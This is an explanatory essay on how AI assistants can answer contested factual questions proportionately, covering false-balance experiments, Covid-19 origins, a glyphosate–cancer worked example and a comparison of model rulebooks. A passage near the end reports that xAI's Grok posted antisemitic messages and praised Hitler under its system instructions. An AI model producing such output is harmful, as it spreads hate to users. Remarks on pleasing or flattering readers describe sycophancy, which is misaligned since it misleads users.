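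### What balanced reports do to readers

In *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science* (2013), Dixon and Clarke randomly assigned 327 people to read one of four news articles. One gave claims for and against a link between vaccines and autism, two gave only one side each, and one covered an unrelated topic. People who read the balanced article were less certain that vaccines do not cause autism and more likely to believe that experts were divided. That belief statistically explained their lower certainty. In *The effect of falsely balanced reporting of the autism-vaccine controversy* (2013), they gave similar articles to 320 students, and those who read the balanced one were also less likely to say they would vaccinate their future children.

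Effects of this kind are real but modest. For the first experiment in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020) wanted to be able to detect an effect of 0.34 standard deviations, a size they based on earlier research on false balance. If two groups differ by that much, about 63% of the people in the higher-scoring group score above the average of the other.

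An article with one claim on each side gave Dixon and Clarke's readers little idea of how the experts divide. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, gave everyone the exact figures. Each of the 393 people in the analysis saw how a panel of leading American economists had responded to one of four statements.

| Statement | Agreed | Uncertain | Disagreed |
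|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars. | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| Letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers. | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| Automation is a central reason why typical US wages have stagnated. | 40% | 35% | 24% |
| Raising the minimum wage makes it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs. | 38% | 27% | 36% |

Some participants saw only the percentages. Others also read short comments from one economist who agreed and one who disagreed. The comments made people think experts agreed less about the carbon tax and taxi fares, but hardly changed their view of the two divided issues. They also made people less likely to think that the experts agreed enough to guide policy on the first two. The effect on perceived agreement was fairly small (partial eta squared of 0.028), accounting for about 3% of the variation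 left after other factors.

Quotations can also exaggerate how far apart people are. The economist who disagreed about taxi fares had written that higher prices were "probably a good policy" but that some people would lose.

In three other experiments, Koehler asked people to estimate the overall scores of ten unnamed films from the number of good, mixed and bad reviews. Adding an extract from the best review and one from the worst made people worse at telling good films from mediocre ones, by 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations. The effect was largest when people had to rate each extract, and so had to read it. Koehler suspects the effect may be larger in real news reports, where readers notice a vivid comment more than a figure in the background.

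### Whether a sentence about the evidence repairs the damage

The usual remedy is a weight-of-evidence statement, a sentence telling the reader how the evidence or expert opinion divides. Imundo and Rapp (2021) tested this in *When fairness is flawed*, using three experiments on climate change. Contrarian views lowered people's estimates of how much experts agree, even when the consensus view was also presented and whether or not the contrarian was an expert. When people then read a weight-of-evidence statement, their estimates did not drop, and some of their ratings rose. Rapp told Northwestern University (2022) that readers take up and use a reminder of the consensus when a report includes one.

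Imundo and Rapp found that a statement of the expert consensus offset a contrarian's influence. In Koehler's experiment, people who saw the number of experts on each side along with two opposing comments judged the consensus less accurately than people who saw only the numbers. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the experiments made different comparisons. An assistant that quotes both sides should therefore also state the consensus, but it may inform the user better by stating how opinion divides and leaving out the paired quotations.

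Giving the majority more voices does not seem to be enough. Schmid and colleagues showed 887 people a mock television debate about vaccination against an invented disease. The panel had either three supporters of vaccination and three deniers, or five supporters and one denier. Outnumbering the denier gave no detectable protection, even when every guest spoke, but a short explanation of false balance before the debate did reduce the harm. The viewers were probably mostly well educated, since the researchers limit their conclusion to people such as university students. When a user asks for a summary of a televised debate, an assistant could likewise begin by pointing out that one guest on each side does not mean experts are evenly split.

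These experiments measured whether readers accepted the consensus. They used either topics on which experts largely agreed or an invented disease whose facts the experimenters could decide. A sentence claiming expert agreement would probably persuade readers just as well if the experts did not agree.

### A consensus declared too early

In early 2020 many scientists and journalists treated the idea that Covid-19 had escaped from a laboratory as a conspiracy theory. The first known patients fell ill in Wuhan in December 2019. Doctors reported in January that 27 of the first 41 hospital patients had a link to a market that sold live animals, while the other 14 did not. Wuhan also had an institute with a large collection of bat coronaviruses. It was reasonable to favour a natural origin, since the related SARS virus had come from animals in 2002. But SARS had also escaped from laboratories several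 times in 2003 and 2004, and nobody had found an animal source for the new virus.

In February 2020, 27 scientists published a letter in *The Lancet* condemning "conspiracy theories suggesting that COVID-19 does not have a natural origin". The letter did not disclose that Peter Daszak, who helped organise it, led a group that had funded research at the Wuhan institute. In March, Kristian Andersen and four colleagues wrote in *The proximal origin of SARS-CoV-2* that they did not believe any laboratory-based scenario was plausible. Andersen had told colleagues in early February that an escape was likely, and has since said that new evidence changed the group's view. The *Washington Post* reported in a headline that experts had already debunked the theory, and corrected it 15 months later because nobody had determined where the virus came from. From February to May 2021, Facebook removed posts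 claiming that the virus was man-made.

Much of this went wrong at the first step, sorting the claim. "It came from a laboratory" could mean that somebody built a weapon, that researchers altered a virus, or that a worker caught a natural virus from a sample. Andersen and colleagues' best evidence was against deliberate engineering. The genome of a natural virus would look much the same whether it first infected a market trader or a laboratory worker, so it could provide little evidence about an accident of that kind. A letter with 27 signatures also does not show what most virologists think.

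Later assessments reached different conclusions:

| When | Who | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | A joint study by the World Health Organization (WHO) and China | An accident was "extremely unlikely", though the head of the WHO said the idea needed more investigation. |
| May 2021 | 18 scientists in *Science* | Both explanations remained viable. |
| August 2021 | US intelligence agencies | Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council favoured a natural origin with low confidence; the FBI favoured an accident with moderate confidence. |
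| July 2022 | Two studies in *Science* | Early cases clustered around the market, and the virus probably passed from animals to people there. |
| February 2023 and January 2025 | The US Department of Energy, then the CIA | An accident was more likely, both with low confidence. |
| June 2025 | The WHO's scientific advisory group | The available evidence favoured animals, but China had not shared the information needed to rule out an accident. |

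In a 2024 survey by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, 168 virologists, epidemiologists and other specialists gave a natural origin for COVID-19 a 77% chance on average and a research accident 21%. The intelligence agencies have published little of their evidence, so outsiders can't easily tell how much weight to give their conclusions.

In March 2020, an assistant could have given an answer about the origin of COVID-19 that would still be true today: "Scientists think the virus probably came from animals, as SARS did, but nobody has found the source. There is no direct evidence of a laboratory accident, and no investigation has ruled one out."

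Some people defend the early dismissals of the laboratory-leak theory because it often came with talk of bioweapons and hostility towards Chinese people. That was a good reason to word answers carefully and to avoid accusing any named researcher without strong evidence, but it did not make an accident less likely. Governments can also overstate the opposite view. In April 2025 the White House replaced a government website about Covid-19 with a page that presents a laboratory leak as the true origin.

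### Drafting the answer

The first sentence should give the best-supported answer to the user's question, with about as much confidence as the evidence allows. The experimental evidence about order is slight. Koehler's participants were more willing to base policy on the experts' view when the comment from the economist who agreed came first (3.25 against 2.87 on a five-point scale), but the order made no clear difference to how much agreement they perceived. A better reason to put the answer first is that some users read only the first sentence, and they would learn nothing about the evidence from "this is a controversial topic".

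Giving two views equal space suggests they have equal support, but strict proportion would be absurd, because a view that 3% of experts hold would get six words in a 200-word answer. A minority view needs enough space for its best argument and the main reply to it. If a user wants to understand why an uncle rejects vaccines, most of the answer may be about the uncle's reasons, but the assistant should still state plainly what the studies found. The assistant doesn't need to mention a view with no serious evidence behind it unless the user has raised it. It can also check a claim before repeating it, and put the correction in the next sentence, more easily than a live interviewer can.

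"Most experts" could mean 51% or 99%, and it can mislead even when it is true. On Koehler's panel, 38% of the economists agreed that raising the minimum wage makes it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, and 36% disagreed. An assistant could truthfully write that most did not agree with the claim or that most did not disagree with it, and the two statements would leave readers with opposite impressions. It would be better to write "Economists on the panel were split, and about a quarter were uncertain." The assistant should also name the kind of expert and the exact claim. "Nearly all", "most" and "a minority of" are more informative than "some", which fits any number.

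A number is worth including if somebody has measured agreement on the claim. *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines* tested messages about the medical consensus. People who saw them estimated agreement among medical scientists at 90% on average, compared with 84% in the control group, and were less inclined to believe that vaccines cause autism. The control group had only 43 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain. If nobody has done a survey, the assistant should not invent a percentage, but it can report what the major scientific bodies have concluded.

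The share of experts who accept a claim is also different from the probability that it is true. Suppose ten doctors each think a treatment has a 60% chance of working. All ten would say it probably works, so "100% of doctors agree" would be accurate, but it would make the treatment sound far more certain to work than any of them believes.

When nobody knows the answer, the assistant should say so and explain why. Perhaps nobody has studied the question, good studies conflict, or someone is withholding the records. It should also distinguish "nobody knows" from "I could not find out", since the first is a claim about everyone's knowledge and needs its own evidence. It helps to add what the evidence has ruled out and what would settle the rest. For the origin of Covid-19, an infected animal from the market's supply chain or the institute's records might do so.

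Many scientists worry that admitting uncertainty will reduce the public's trust in them. *The Effects of Uncertainty Frames in Three Science Communication Topics* (Gustafson and Rice, 2019) notes that research on this has given inconsistent results. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles and colleagues, 2020) found that a numerical range reduced trust only slightly, while vaguer verbal statements of uncertainty reduced it more. So "between 10,000 and 14,000" is usually better than "about 12,000, although there is some uncertainty".

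Statements of uncertainty can mislead too. The revised web page on autism from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention states that studies have not ruled out a link with infant vaccines. Nautilus reports an experiment with more than 2,900 US adults in which those who read the new wording thought vaccines were riskier than did those who read the agency's older statement about the lack of evidence for a link. "Not ruled out" is true of almost any imaginable harm, so an assistant should instead tell the user how large an effect the studies could have missed.

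### One question answered three ways

Suppose a user asks, "Did Covid-19 come from a laboratory?" The three answers below share two sentences, and bold type marks the sentences that differ.

False balance:

> **Scientists disagree about whether Covid-19 came from an animal or a laboratory.** The first known outbreak was in Wuhan, a city with a market that sold live animals and an institute that studied bat coronaviruses. Many of the first patients had a link to the market. **Some experts find this convincing, while others suspect an accident at the institute. Both sides make strong arguments.**

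False certainty:

> **No, Covid-19 came from an animal.** The first known outbreak was in Wuhan, a city with a market that sold live animals and an institute that studied bat coronaviruses. Many of the first patients had a link to the market. **Scientists have debunked the theory that the virus escaped from the institute.**

Proportionate:

> **Nobody knows for certain, but most of the published evidence points to an animal.** The first known outbreak was in Wuhan, a city with a market that sold live animals and an institute that studied bat coronaviruses. Many of the first patients had a link to the market. **But nobody has found an infected animal from there, and China has not shared the records that could rule out an accident at the institute. In a 2024 survey, specialists gave a natural origin a 77% chance on average. The FBI and the CIA think an accident is more likely, the CIA with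 low confidence.**

Almost every sentence in the first answer is true, but the answer is misleading because a reader would probably guess that the experts are evenly split. It may also please more readers than the other two, which is a reason not to judge answers by reader approval alone. The second answer states as fact a claim that specialists consider about 77% likely. That is well below the 91% threshold for a claim that would do ten times as much harm if stated when false as if withheld when true.

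The third answer is the longest, though a user in a hurry could stop after its first sentence. Someone who trusts intelligence agencies more than virologists may think it leans too far towards an animal origin, but it gives that person enough information to say why.

A proportionate answer does not have to be in the middle. If a user asks whether the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, the assistant should begin with "No" and then describe the large studies that looked for a link and found none.

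## A worked case: does glyphosate cause cancer?

Glyphosate is the most widely used weedkiller in the world. Monsanto, which now belongs to Bayer, introduced it in 1974 under the name Roundup. Scientists, regulators and juries disagree about whether it causes cancer, partly because they were answering different questions and required different amounts of proof.

### Separating the questions

If a user asks "Does glyphosate cause cancer?", the assistant should first separate three questions. The hazard question is whether glyphosate can cause cancer at any dose. The risk question is whether it does so at the doses people usually get. The legal question is whether the maker has to pay someone who used it and fell ill.

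The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization (WHO), answered the hazard question in 2015 by classifying glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". FactCheck.org's *Politicians Say Glyphosate Weedkiller Causes Cancer But Evidence Not Clear-Cut* (2026) explains that IARC found "limited" evidence in people, "sufficient" evidence in laboratory animals and "strong" evidence of a mechanism. The category, which also includes red meat and night shift work, describes how strong the evidence is, not how large the danger is. Even careful outlets get the category wrong. Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) reports it as "possibly carcinogenic", which is IARC's next category down.

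In 2016 a joint committee of the WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization concluded that glyphosate in food was unlikely to cause cancer. The committee considered only the tiny amounts that people eat, so its conclusion does not contradict IARC's. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has concluded since 1991 that glyphosate is not likely to cause cancer. The European Chemicals Agency found no convincing evidence in 2022 that it does, and the European Union renewed glyphosate's approval in 2023. But sorting the claims does not remove the whole disagreement, because the regulators also interpret the animal and cell studies differently from IARC.

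The risk depends heavily on a person's exposure. According to the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences (NIEHS), factory staff, professional sprayers and farm workers get the highest doses, and the general public gets much less. The calculation below therefore tests the claim that spraying glyphosate products heavily for years raises the risk of non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a group of blood cancers, by about 40%. Roughly 2% of Americans develop this cancer at some point, so a 40% increase would bring the risk to about 2.8%.

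### Who owes reasons to whom

Under US pesticide law, the company bears the burden of proof first. It must submit its test results, and the EPA must conclude that the product will not cause "unreasonable adverse effects", taking its benefits into account. Once the EPA has approved a label, the burden shifts to anyone who wants a cancer warning added, because they have to petition the agency. The existing label therefore has the kind of presumption that Whately described.

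The EPA's position is less secure than it sounds. In 2022 a federal appeals court threw out the agency's 2020 decision on glyphosate. In August 2026 the EPA published a list of studies for comment and planned a new risk assessment for late that year (EPA, 2026). In September it agreed with the US health department to widen the review. It now expects to finish early in 2027 (Neeley, 2026, *EPA, HHS partner on glyphosate study*).

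In a civil trial, the person suing has the burden of proof, but only has to show that the claim is more likely true than not. In 2018 a California jury awarded $289 million to Dewayne Johnson, a school groundskeeper with lymphoma, and judges later cut the award to about $20 million. Monsanto has won other trials. In Missouri, John Durnell blamed 20 years of Roundup use for his lymphoma, and a jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label carried no warning. According to Ballotpedia's *Monsanto Company v. Durnell*, the same jury rejected his claims of negligence and defective design.

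Whether glyphosate causes cancer in general is a separate question from whether it caused one person's cancer, and answering one does not settle the other. Suppose 100 heavy users would have developed lymphoma anyway and glyphosate adds another 40 cases, so that it caused 40 of the 140, or 29%. A user with lymphoma and no other evidence would then fall short of the civil standard of "more likely than not", even if glyphosate does cause cancer. To win, the user would need evidence about their own case, such as unusually heavy exposure or the absence of other likely causes.

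On 25 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court overturned Durnell's award by seven votes to two in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell*. The majority held that federal law stops states from requiring a cancer warning that the EPA has not required. The Court did not decide whether glyphosate causes cancer, so the ruling should not change an assistant's estimate of whether it does. Hjelmaas, in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*, expects the decision to end the main argument in thousands of other cases.

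The lawsuits prove little about whether glyphosate causes cancer. An aide to Senator Cory Booker told FactCheck.org that they support the estimate that thousands of Americans have got cancer from glyphosate. But about 80,000 Americans develop non-Hodgkin lymphoma each year, and many of them would have used such a common product whether or not it is dangerous. *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) reports that Bayer's proposed $7.25 billion settlement had a judge's preliminary approval by July. The settlement mainly shows how much the company would pay to end the litigation.

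An assistant has no reason to adopt any of these burdens for the factual question, on which both sides face the same standard.

### What studies of people have found

The first warnings came from case-control studies, which ask people with a disease and similar people without it about their past exposures. Most of those available to IARC found somewhat more lymphoma among glyphosate users. But people with cancer may search their memories harder for a cause, and some of the studies did not adjust for other pesticides participants had used.

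The Agricultural Health Study avoids the memory problem by asking pesticide applicators in Iowa and North Carolina about their work and then following them for years. *Cancer Incidence among Glyphosate-Exposed Pesticide Applicators in the Agricultural Health Study*, by De Roos, Blair and colleagues (2004), examined 57,311 applicators and found no link between glyphosate and cancer overall. A 2018 update by Gabriella Andreotti and colleagues, with more than 54,000 applicators, also found none. The heaviest users had 13% less non-Hodgkin lymphoma than non-users, with a 95% confidence interval from 36% less to 20% more. The study's weakness is that more than a third of the applicators did not answer a second questionnaire, so the researchers had to estimate their later use. Errors in such estimates usually make a real effect look smaller.

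In 2019 Luoping Zhang and colleagues combined the Agricultural Health Study with five case-control studies, using only the most heavily exposed group in each. They found 41% more lymphoma in these groups than in people who had not used glyphosate (95% confidence interval 13% to 75%). They used a figure from the Agricultural Health Study that excludes the most recent 20 years of spraying, because cancer can take decades to develop. That figure was 12% more lymphoma, whereas including those years gave 13% less. The EPA questioned the focus on the highest exposures. Zhang told FactCheck.org that the focus was common sense, since a real effect should be largest at those exposures.

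An assistant should not count the combined figure of 41% and the Agricultural Health Study as separate pieces of evidence, because the study contributes about half the weight in that figure. The five case-control studies alone show 84% more lymphoma on average.

The same overlap affects *Pesticide use and risk of non-Hodgkin lymphoid malignancies in agricultural cohorts* (2019), which pooled the American applicators with farmers in France and Norway. It found no link with non-Hodgkin lymphoma overall but a higher risk of its most common subtype, diffuse large B-cell lymphoma. Testing several subtypes makes a chance finding more likely, though this one deserves a follow-up. Gagnier and O'Connor (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Glyphosate-Based Herbicide Exposure*, again found more lymphoma at higher exposures, but a review adds evidence only to the extent that it includes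 new studies.

### Animals and cells

IARC's animal evidence included a rare kidney cancer and a cancer of the blood vessels in male mice. The EPA attributed none of the tumours to glyphosate. It cited the very high doses given to some mice and a re-examination that found a previously missed kidney tumour in the untreated group.

Chance findings are a serious problem here because there are so many comparisons. Greim, Saltmiras and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation of carcinogenic potential of the herbicide glyphosate*, reviewed 14 long-term rodent studies. If each study compared 20 types of tumour in each sex (an illustrative number), there would be 560 comparisons, and up to 28 could look significant at the 5% level by chance.

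A study published in June 2025 reported various cancers, including leukaemia early in life, in rats exposed to glyphosate from before birth at doses based on European safety limits. If the finding holds up, it matters more than the older studies because the doses were so low. Germany's risk assessment institute replied that earlier experiments with far higher doses had found nothing similar. Alan Boobis, who led the 2016 joint committee, told FactCheck.org that the researchers had been reluctant to let outsiders examine their raw data. Since the researchers hold that evidence, they should bear the burden of producing it.

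IARC found strong evidence that glyphosate damages DNA, while the EPA and the joint committee found no such damage in mammals that swallowed it. But people who spray glyphosate mostly get it on their skin, and the products they use contain other ingredients that may be harmful.

In November 2026, researchers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which include NIEHS, released three reviews of the evidence. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (2026), a press release from an environmental group, describes the evidence as strong in animals and somewhat inconsistent in people, and says the findings mirror IARC's. But NIEHS's *Protocol Development* explains that the team dropped the steps for grading the overall strength of the evidence. An assistant should therefore not report that NIH has classified glyphosate as a carcinogen.

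### Evidence from people with money at stake

In 2000 a journal published a review by Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro concluding that Roundup posed no health risk to humans. A court case in 2017 revealed an email in which a Monsanto employee suggested that the company write a new paper and have outside scientists "just edit & sign their names". The employee added that this was how Monsanto had handled the 2000 review. The journal retracted the review in late 2025, after other papers had cited it 614 times. The journal's editor objected to the undisclosed company authorship and to the review's reliance on Monsanto's unpublished studies when other studies existed. Bayer maintains that the acknowledgements disclosed Monsanto's role.

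Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues, in *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* (2026), want the journal to reverse the retraction. They argue that nobody has found fraud or a scientific error in the review, and that later panels with access to all the data reached similar conclusions. Some of the signatories work for chemical companies or consultancies. Borgert and colleagues are right that the retraction is not evidence that glyphosate causes cancer. But the review can no longer count as an independent opinion that it doesn't. Since the review also contained no experiments of its own, an assistant can give it a likelihood ratio of 1.

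The review may still affect an assistant's starting doubt. Undark (2025) reports that health agencies and Wikipedia relied on it, and that many AI models are trained partly on Wikipedia. More retractions could follow, as another publisher is investigating two papers whose authors appear in Monsanto's internal documents, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026).

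Experts on the other side have financial ties too. Zhang, for example, has testified for people suing over Roundup. Funding is also less of a reason to doubt a result that goes against the sponsor's interest. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of glyphosate exposure and risk of lymphohematopoietic cancers* (Chang and Delzell, 2016) found about 30% more non-Hodgkin lymphoma among people who had ever used glyphosate, even though Monsanto paid for the paper and one of its executives commented on a draft. Chang and Delzell did not consider this proof of a causal link, but their result shows that researchers hostile to Monsanto are not the only ones who find a raised risk in the early studies.

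### Putting numbers on the claim

The fourth step is to set a prior. IARC has classified about a fifth of the roughly 1,000 agents it has examined as carcinogenic or probably carcinogenic. It mostly examines agents that people already suspect, and few of those raise the risk of this cancer by as much as 40%, so an illustrative prior of 10% seems reasonable.

An assistant can first estimate likelihood ratios for the human studies from their published figures. For each result, it compares how probable that result would be if glyphosate caused 40% more lymphoma and if it had no effect, given the margin of error. At face value, the case-control results are about 220 times as probable if glyphosate has that effect, while the Agricultural Health Study's result is about 55 times as probable if it has none. Ratios this large in opposite directions suggest that at least one kind of study is misleading.

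The fifth step is to correct for this. If faulty memories and exposure to other pesticides inflate the case-control results by 30%, their ratio falls to about 9. If poor exposure records would make a real 40% increase look like 20% in the Agricultural Health Study, its ratio becomes about 1/5. Both corrections are illustrative, as is the ratio of 3 for the animal and cell studies.

| Evidence | Illustrative likelihood ratio | Probability of the claim afterwards |
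|---|---|---|
| Prior | – | 10% |
| Case-control studies | 9 | 50% |
| Agricultural Health Study | 1/5 | 17% |
| Animal and cell studies | 3 | 38% |
| Retracted review, verdicts and Supreme Court ruling | 1 | 38% |

The 38% result is only as reliable as its assumptions, so the next table changes them one at a time. The numbers in the table are also illustrative.

| Changed assumption | Probability of the claim |
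|---|---|
| Prior of 2% | 10% |
| Prior of 25% | 64% |
| Case-control results not inflated at all | 94% |
| Case-control results inflated by 50% | 9% |
| Agricultural Health Study taken at face value | 5% |
| Agricultural Health Study figure that ignores the last 20 years of spraying | 78% |
| Animal and cell studies ignored | 17% |

Most of the disagreement comes from two technical questions: how well people with cancer remember in interviews what they sprayed, and how long lymphoma takes to develop. Someone who trusts the interviews and expects a long delay will be confident that glyphosate is dangerous, while someone who doubts both will be nearly as confident that it is not. Monsanto's conduct, which politicians argue about much more, hardly affects the result once an assistant sets aside the papers the company influenced.

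### A gardener and a professional sprayer

The threshold from the third step depends on the harm each mistake would do. A false alarm might lead a gardener to buy a more toxic weedkiller, and a true warning would do little for one who sprays only a few times a year. A professional has much more to lose if the assistant fails to warn of a real danger.

The probability is also lower for a gardener than for heavy users. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that an effect in heavy users would also be noticeable in a gardener. The probability for the gardener is then a tenth of 38%, or about 4%.

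| User | Harm if false : harm if withheld (illustrative) | Threshold for "this raises your risk of lymphoma" | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home gardener | 4 : 1 | 80% | 4% |
| Professional sprayer | 1 : 1 | 50% | 38% |

The assistant should not state the claim as fact to either user. No row in the earlier table changes this for the gardener, since even 94% would become only about 9%. For the sprayer, three of the seven changes would raise the probability above the threshold, so the assistant should explain that experts disagree and why.

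Advice about precautions needs much less proof. If missing a real danger is 20 times as bad as wearing gloves unnecessarily, precautions are justified once the probability of danger reaches about 5%, and every row for the sprayer meets that threshold. The assistant should therefore recommend protection to anyone who sprays for a living. An American gardener should also read the label, because Bayer began replacing glyphosate in its products for home use in 2023.

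### A model answer

For a user who asks "Does glyphosate cause cancer?" and gives no other details, the assistant could write:

> Glyphosate might cause cancer in people who spray it heavily for years, but the evidence conflicts. Some studies found more non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a blood cancer, in heavy users, while the largest, of over 54,000 American pesticide applicators, found no link. The World Health Organization's cancer agency calls glyphosate "probably carcinogenic", meaning it probably can cause cancer at some dose. US and European regulators think normal use is unlikely to cause cancer, though the US agency is reviewing its assessment. Occasional gardening involves far less exposure, and there is little sign that traces in food cause cancer. People who spray for a living can reduce their exposure by wearing gloves and long sleeves and washing afterwards. Companies and lawyers have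 paid some of the experts on each side.

Christopher Portier, who took part in IARC's review, would probably find this answer too weak. He says the evidence has become stronger since 2015, according to The New Lede's *Scientists call for urgent action on glyphosate, citing strong links to cancer* (2026). A critic who agrees with him could object that the answer sets one negative study against several positive ones, barely uses the animal evidence, and cites the EPA's view without mentioning that a court threw out the agency's last decision. Leaving out the court ruling is a real fault, and a longer answer should correct it.

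A critic on the other side would say that "it might" frightens people about a product that regivers have repeatedly approved, using company data that IARC did not have. This critic would open with "Probably not". Those words also fairly describe the claim about heavy users, at 38%, and would be a better opening for a gardener. But a professional sprayer who read only those two words might decide not to wear gloves.

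## Putting the default in writing: what existing rules say

Two assistants could follow every step of the glyphosate case and still open their answers differently, one with "might" and the other with "probably not". Written rules make such choices more consistent and let outsiders see and challenge them. Wikipedia has had rules for contested claims for more than 20 years, while AI companies and the US government wrote theirs recently. The rules differ on who must give reasons, how much support is enough, and what happens in a tie.

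### Wikipedia

Wikipedia's verifiability policy puts the burden of proof on the editor who adds or restores material. The editor meets it by citing a reliable source that directly supports the text. Editors need citations only for quotations and for statements that someone has challenged or is likely to challenge. An obvious statement therefore stands until somebody questions it, like an assumption in the Carneades model. Extraordinary claims need several high-quality sources.

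Even when material has a citation, editors who want to include it have to persuade those who object. When they can't agree, the article usually goes back to how it was before the dispute, much as Whately would have recommended. Under the stricter policy on living people, editors should immediately remove any contentious statement that has a poor source or none.

Under a separate policy on neutrality, editors should give significant views space in proportion to their prominence in reliable sources, whatever the public thinks of them. Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales suggested a test: if a significant minority holds a view, it should be easy to name prominent supporters. A view held by only a tiny minority does not belong in Wikipedia, except perhaps in an article about that view.

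These rules suit an encyclopedia better than an assistant. An editor can leave a fringe theory out of the article on the Moon, but an assistant has to respond when a user asks about it. Most questions to an assistant have no earlier version to restore. Wikipedia also follows its sources on purpose, even when they are wrong. Under these rules, an encyclopedia in 1984 would have blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid, whereas an assistant could at least have described Marshall and Warren's results and how they might be tested.

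### OpenAI's Model Spec

In the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI asked the assistant to describe the significant views on a disputed topic and give each one attention in proportion to its acceptance and supporting evidence. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced that version, the company encouraged thoughtful answers to politically sensitive questions "without promoting any particular agenda". Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists "Assume an objective point of view" among the user-level rules, which means users can override it.

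OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention a clarification on 18 August 2026 of how assistants should handle "false or unsupported premises". False premises and unsupported ones call for different replies. If a user assumes that the measles vaccine causes autism, an assistant can correct them. But if a user assumes that the council lowered a speed limit to collect more fines, and the assistant finds nothing about the council's reasons, it should only call the premise unsupported.

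On 29 October 2026 OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec around five values, including honesty and human agency. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a model may now take a side when someone asks it to but should otherwise approach questions objectively. The model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. Honesty also means being truthful about the model's uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

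OpenAI's updated Model Spec limits how far a model may act on its own idea of what a user needs. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the spec's warning that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". For contested claims, this suggests that an assistant should not give a conservative answer to a user who seems conservative but hasn't asked for one. An assistant that thinks a user is mistaken can give its reasons and let the user decide whether to accept them.

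A claim can be widely accepted in one country and rejected in another. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) barred personalization and localization from overriding any principle above the weakest level, except to comply with the law. Objectivity ranked above that level, so ChatGPT was not supposed to become vaguer about evolution in a country where few people accept it.

### Claude's constitution

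In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith write that Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to fixed rules. Clear rules are predictable, violations are easier to detect, and a model that follows them is harder to manipulate. But situations often arise that nobody foresaw when writing the rules, and following the rules rigidly can then do harm. Anthropic thinks rules make the most sense where mistakes would be severe, where judgment may be unreliable, or where people could exploit the lack of a firm commitment.

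These conditions help determine which parts of a default should be fixed. A fixed rule makes sense for accusations, where mistakes are seriously harmful and people may try to exploit the standard. How much space a minority view should get varies too much between questions for a fixed rule to work well.

Askell and Carlsmith also worry that a narrow rule can teach a model a broader lesson. If Claude learned to always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics, even when this did not help, it might come to care more about covering itself than about meeting people's needs. A rule that every answer must present both sides could have a similar effect.

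Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, which implies that it doesn't need to do so on the shape of the earth. Claude should also match its confidence to the evidence, even if an official scientific or government body disagrees. Anthropic regards deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy as a breach of honesty.

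OpenAI's and Anthropic's approaches overlap more than this suggests. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* also asks models to use good judgment "in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". But Mowshowitz sees OpenAI's document as rules for action and Anthropic's as a description of character, and thinks the contrast may have widened.

### The US government and xAI

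In July 2025 President Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which covers the language models that federal agencies buy. It contains two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first requires models to be truthful, prioritize historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second prohibits developers from intentionally building in partisan judgments unless users ask for them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write both principles into their contracts.

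The order gives companies something like a burden of production. By disclosing a model's instructions, specifications or test results, they can be open about the judgments they have built into it. If an agency cancels a contract because a company broke the principles, the company pays for removing the model. The order does not specify how much evidence of bias an agency needs before it cancels.

The second principle's only example of an "ideological dogma" is diversity, equity and inclusion, which conservatives oppose much more than liberals do. The order's supporters can point to a real failure, an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings. But people will find it hard to accept a rule as neutral if it calls their own side's ideas dogma. The first principle would be easier for both sides to accept, and it already provides most of the guidance needed on factual claims.

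xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, began publishing Grok's instructions in May 2025. In July they included a presumption that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. They also told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. xAI deleted the second instruction after Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. The company later put the blame mainly on other instructions, which told Grok not to be afraid of offending people. "Well substantiated" is a reasonable standard of proof, but it should apply to every claim, whichever side the claim offends.

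### Where the rules pull apart

| Rules | Who owes reasons | How much is enough | In a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | The editor who adds or restores material | A reliable source, or several for an extraordinary claim | The article usually stays as it was |
| Model Spec, February 2025 | No particular side | Attention depends on acceptance and evidence | Describe the significant views |
| Claude's constitution | No particular side | Confidence should match the evidence | Represent several perspectives |
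| US order | Companies, about judgments they build in | Not specified | Acknowledge the uncertainty |

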